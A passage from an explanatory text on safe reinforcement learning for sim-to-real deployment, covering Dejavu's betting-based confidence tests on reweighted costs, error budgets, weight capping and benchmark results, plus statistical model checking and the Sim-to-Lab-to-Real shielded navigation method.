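2. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and with a penalty for moving away from it. Then freeze it.
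3. Reweight the costs in the recorded episodes to estimate the candidate's real cost return, and calculate an upper confidence limit U.
4. If U is within the budget, deploy the candidate as the new baseline and start a new set of recordings.
5. Otherwise record more baseline episodes and check again, up to a maximum.
6. If the candidate still fails, keep the baseline and its recordings and train another candidate.

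The test adds no risk because the candidate policy doesn't act in the real environment until it passes, and the baseline would have been running anyway. SOOPER, by contrast, lets a new policy act as long as the baseline can still take over.

For an episode of H steps, the reweighted cost is

X = Σ γ^t × min(w_t, w_max) × c_t, summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

where w_t is the product of the action weights up to step t. A cost at step t depends only on the actions up to then, so later weights stay out of it. The cap w_max gives X a known maximum, which the confidence limit requires. If an episode could continue beyond step H, the developer adds γ^H c_max/(1 − γ) to U to cover the missing costs.

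Importance sampling works only if the baseline sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take. If the two-route robot's baseline always took the long route, its recordings would contain no evidence about the short one.

### A confidence limit from betting

An ordinary 95% confidence limit is valid if it is calculated only once. A developer who recalculates it after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the developer checks it.

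Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each episode, that its reweighted cost will be below the budget. After each episode, the capital changes to

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y)),

where Y is the reweighted cost divided by its maximum, m is the budget divided by the same maximum, and λ is now the size of the bet. If the candidate's real cost is at or above the budget, the gambler cannot expect to gain from any bet. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 0.05, a capital of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is within budget. The limit U is below the budget exactly when the capital has reached this level.

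For the candidate with q = 0.3, the maximum of X is 1.5, so m = 0.05 / 1.5 = 0.033. With λ = 0.337, an episode without a fall raises the capital by 1.1%, and a fall cuts it by about a third. The baseline falls in 2% of episodes, so the capital takes about 980 episodes on average to reach 20. For a candidate with q = 0.5, which uses the whole budget, the expected capital stays at 1.

The choice of λ affects only the speed of the test, as long as the developer fixes each bet before seeing the episode. The value 0.337 depends on the candidate's true cost, which the developer doesn't know, so Dejavu sets its bets from a running estimate of the mean and variance.

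### How much data a test needs

Tangri and Calliess prove two bounds on the average number of episodes before a safe candidate passes. Let s be the slack, the budget minus the candidate's cost, and σ² the variance of X. Let Γ be the maximum of X minus the budget. Ignoring costs after step H, the average is at least

2 ln(1/α) × the larger of (1 + σ²/s²)/κ and Γ/s,

where κ is a number close to 1 in this example. With the best simple choice of a fixed bet, it is at most

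4(ln(1/α) + ln κ) × the larger of 1 + σ²/s² and Γ/s.

The table applies the bounds to the two-route robot with a baseline of q = 0.2 and α = 0.05 for a single test.

| Candidate's share of short crossings, q | Real cost (budget 0.05) | Weight of each fall | Episodes needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 1.5 | 655 to 1,340 |
| 0.417 | 0.042 | 2.08 | 7,260 to 14,800 |
| 0.45 | 0.045 | 2.25 | 23,500 to 47,800 |

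The candidate with q = 0.45 needs 36 times as much data as the one with q = 0.3. Its slack is a quarter as large, which multiplies the requirement by 16, and the larger weight of each fall multiplies it by another 2.25. Running the q = 0.3 candidate directly would take 430 to 890 episodes by the same bounds, so reweighting requires about 50% more data.

Updating the policy in smaller steps takes fewer episodes. Promoting q = 0.3 first and then testing q = 0.45 on that policy's data takes 16,100 to 32,900 episodes in total if both tests use α = 0.05, about a third fewer than testing q = 0.45 directly. The robot also earns more reward while the second test runs.

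The middle row is the conservative policy, which worst-case planning produced for fall probabilities of up to 0.12. It passes with less than a third of the data that q = 0.45 needs, and its reward is only 0.13 lower. The ideal policy, q = 0.5, has no slack, so it can pass only by error. The test remains valid however the candidate was trained, but training against a stricter budget in the simulator makes a candidate easier to approve, and an optimistic simulator wastes data on candidates that fail.

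Some candidates are safe but too close to the budget to pass with the data available. Dejavu abandons a test early if the gambler's capital is growing too slowly to reach its target in the remaining episodes. Abandoning a test that would have succeeded means losing a good candidate, but it harms no one.

### One error budget for unlimited updates

Dejavu divides one lifetime error budget α among all the tests it will ever run. The first baseline's tests share α/2, the second's share α/6, the third's share α/12, and so on, for a total of α. If every test instead had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the upper bound on the chance of approving at least one would again reach 100% after 20 tests.

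Each baseline may need several tests before a candidate passes, so part of its share of α is reserved for later tests. For the first baseline, the first test uses an error rate of α/4, and any later tests divide another α/4 in shrinking portions. With α = 0.05, the first test uses 0.0125 and, if it fails, the second uses 0.00625.

If a candidate passes, Dejavu carries that test's allowance over to the next baseline, so the second opening test can use about 0.018. This reuse doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the approved policy was safe, no error occurred and the allowance is still available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee had already failed, and the calculation counts only the first failure. If candidates keep passing, the allowance rises towards 0.65α, whereas simply dividing the budget would shrink it towards zero.

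A stricter α adds relatively little to the data requirement, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. At α = 0.0125 instead of 0.05, the two-route candidate with q = 0.3 needs about 960 to 1,960 episodes.

The lifetime guarantee requires developers not to use the current baseline's recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the next candidate. If they adjusted the simulator until a candidate did well on those recordings, they would be fitting the candidate to the data used to test it. They may use recordings from earlier baselines, or collect separate data for calibration.

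### When the weights hit the cap

The guarantee assumes that the product of the weights never exceeds w_max. If it does, the cap lowers the estimated cost, and an unsafe candidate can pass.

Suppose the developers in the two-route example set w_max = 2 and test the policy that always takes the short route. Its weight on a short crossing is 1 / 0.2 = 5, but the cap reduces it to 2. The estimated cost is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, so with enough data the policy passes the test, although its real cost is 0.10.

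Developers can detect this problem from the "retained mass", the average weight after capping. Without a cap, the average weight is always 1. With the cap, it is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 here, because long crossings have a weight of 0. The cap has therefore removed 60% of the weight.

Even small differences between policies can cause trouble in long episodes. If the two policies have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.001 at every step, the logarithm of the weight falls by an average of 0.001 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Assuming the log weight is normally distributed, it exceeds 1 in about 8% of episodes after 1,000 steps. Capping the weight at e ≈ 2.72, as in the Dejavu experiments, would then leave a retained mass of about 0.71.

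Capping each step's weight separately would be worse than capping the product, which lets weights above and below 1 offset each other before the cap applies. With a cap of 1 per step, each fall of the two-route baseline would count at most once, and a candidate that always took the short route would have an estimated cost of 0.02, the same as the baseline.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. The "real" environment was a second simulator with different parameters, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. A two-legged runner had to stay below a speed limit, with motors 10% to 30% stronger in the real environment than in training. A navigating robot had to avoid 16 hazard regions, with stronger motors and a one-step delay. On a small frozen lake, a move succeeded 50% of the time in training but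 only 30% to 40% in the real environment. The total error budget was 10%, with 7.5% for the updates and 2.5% for a test of the first policy.

| Method | Where it trains | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | Real environment | Often over budget | Highest |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Real environment | Safe | Hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Randomised simulators | Safe | Below Dejavu |
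| Dejavu | Simulator, with real data for tests | Safe | Highest of the safe methods |

SPiDR used no real data for training, but its result depended on tuning the penalty weight λ separately for each real environment. The researchers tried four or five values on each task and ran each three times in the real environment. Among the values with the fewest unsafe runs, they kept the one with the highest reward. On the runner, the recommended starting value was 7, and they chose 0.1. On the frozen lake, the starting value of 120 was so high that no policy could meet the penalised budget, and they chose 5. Dejavu used main settings from a separate benchmark and needed no such adjustment.

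Dejavu used most of its allowance of real data, on average 9.6 million steps for the runner, 8.7 million for the navigation task and 0.8 million for the lake. One reason is that the score has a wide range. The reweighted cost can reach 272 in an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, while the runner's budget is 5. The lower bound implies that a candidate with a real cost of 4 would need more than 2,100 episodes on average to pass the first test, but a test may add at most 1,024. Tangri and Calliess call the need for data the method's main limitation.

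The formal guarantee does not strictly hold in these experiments, because the weights hit the cap. The mean retained mass was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for navigation and 0.98 for the lake. If costs were unrelated to the weights, a retained mass of 0.80 would make the estimate 20% too low, so a runner with a real cost of 6 would have an estimated cost of 4.8 and could pass.

The theorem about the cap allows much larger errors. If the retained mass were the same at every step, the cost estimate could be too low by up to 20 for the runner, 8 for navigation and 1.3 for the lake, against budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4. The true errors are probably far smaller, because retained mass is highest early in an episode, when costs count most, and because the theorem assumes the maximum cost wherever the cap applies. But the worst error occurs when the actions the candidate favours most are also the dangerous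 ones, which is the case a safety test should catch.

The evidence for safety in these experiments therefore comes mostly from a direct check, in which the researchers ran every policy that Dejavu deployed in at least 256 separate episodes. The share of runs with an unsafe policy stayed within the permitted 10% on all three tasks. With 20 runs per task, this only weakly confirms the 10% figure, since even 20 runs without a single unsafe policy would leave a rate of up to 14% possible.

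Dejavu also assumes independent episodes and, like ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, an unchanging environment with a reset after each episode.

### Statistical tests inside the simulator

When no safe baseline exists, developers can still run many tests in the simulator. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, from August 2026, combines training with statistical model checking, which runs a policy on randomly drawn scenarios and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. In this paper, each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.

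The method begins with a small region of starting states that a conventional controller can handle according to a simplified linear model. It trains a neural policy on scenarios from this region, then tests it on new ones. If the policy fails a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. Once a policy passes every test, the method enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process, until it can't enlarge the region in any direction.

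A policy that passes has a failure rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. The formula for clean trials gives 459 scenarios in a row without a failure, which is easy in a simulator but would be slow and dangerous on a drone. However, repeated tests raise the same problem as in high-confidence policy improvement. If each of 50 slightly unsafe policies had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 39%, so each test needs a stricter confidence level for the final 99% to cover the whole search.

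The final region was 6.14 times the size of the initial one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times for a quadrotor. If these figures are volumes, both correspond to an average stretch of about 57% along each axis, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. Four deep reinforcement learning methods failed the test on both systems, with failure rates in the enlarged regions of 7% to 20% for the cart and 15% to 54% for the quadrotor.

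Hardware tests compared two versions of the policy with the conventional controller. The version trained with noise in its observations and actions brought the real cart to rest within two seconds from every starting position, while the conventional controller took about 19 to 20 seconds. On the real quadrotor, that version also flew the smoothest path and had the lowest tracking error, even with a powerful fan blowing at the drone, while the conventional controller failed in the wind.

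A policy that passes in one simulator can still fail elsewhere. The first-stage policies had also passed, for the smaller region, but the cart policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the system when deployed, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The 1% limit applies only to scenarios drawn from the simulator that produced it, and the researchers leave a closer link to real-world guarantees to future work. The size of the verified region may still help predict which policies will transfer, as they propose, but the evidence comes from only two systems.

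### A realistic rehearsal and a shield

A more realistic simulator can serve as an intermediate stage between training and deployment. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) uses this approach for a robot that navigates rooms with a colour camera and no depth sensor. In the first stage, "Sim", the robot can make mistakes freely. The second stage, "Lab", has more realistic scenes and treats safety more strictly, so the robot already has to avoid collisions while it learns.

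The robot has two policies, one for reaching the goal and a backup for avoiding obstacles. A safety critic estimates how close the robot will come to a failure even if it does its best to avoid one. Whenever the estimate crosses a threshold, a shield replaces the first policy's action with the backup's. The critic learns from distances to failure, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. In the comparison, it led to far fewer violations than two earlier critics that learned only from whether a collision had occurred.

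Training in the Lab stage also produces a guarantee for rooms the robot has never seen. The policy contains a few random numbers that vary its route around obstacles, and training adjusts their probability distribution. A PAC-Bayes bound ("probably approximately correct") then limits how much worse the robot will do on average in new rooms than in the training rooms. A standard form of the bound subtracts

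√( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

from the average success rate in N training rooms, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before this training. With 1,000 rooms, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula subtracts about 0.10, so a success rate of 95% in training guarantees about 85% in new rooms. A robot that adapts more closely to its training rooms has a larger divergence and a weaker guarantee.

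Hsu and colleagues obtained guaranteed rates of 70% to 90% for performance and safety, and tested the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. Even 90% would be too low for the two-route robot, whose budget allows a fall in only 5% of episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. Real rooms differ from the Lab's in images, physics and layout, so the guarantee applies to them only to the extent that the Lab resembles them. During deployment, the shield can prevent some of the resulting accidents if the critic detects the danger from real camera images.
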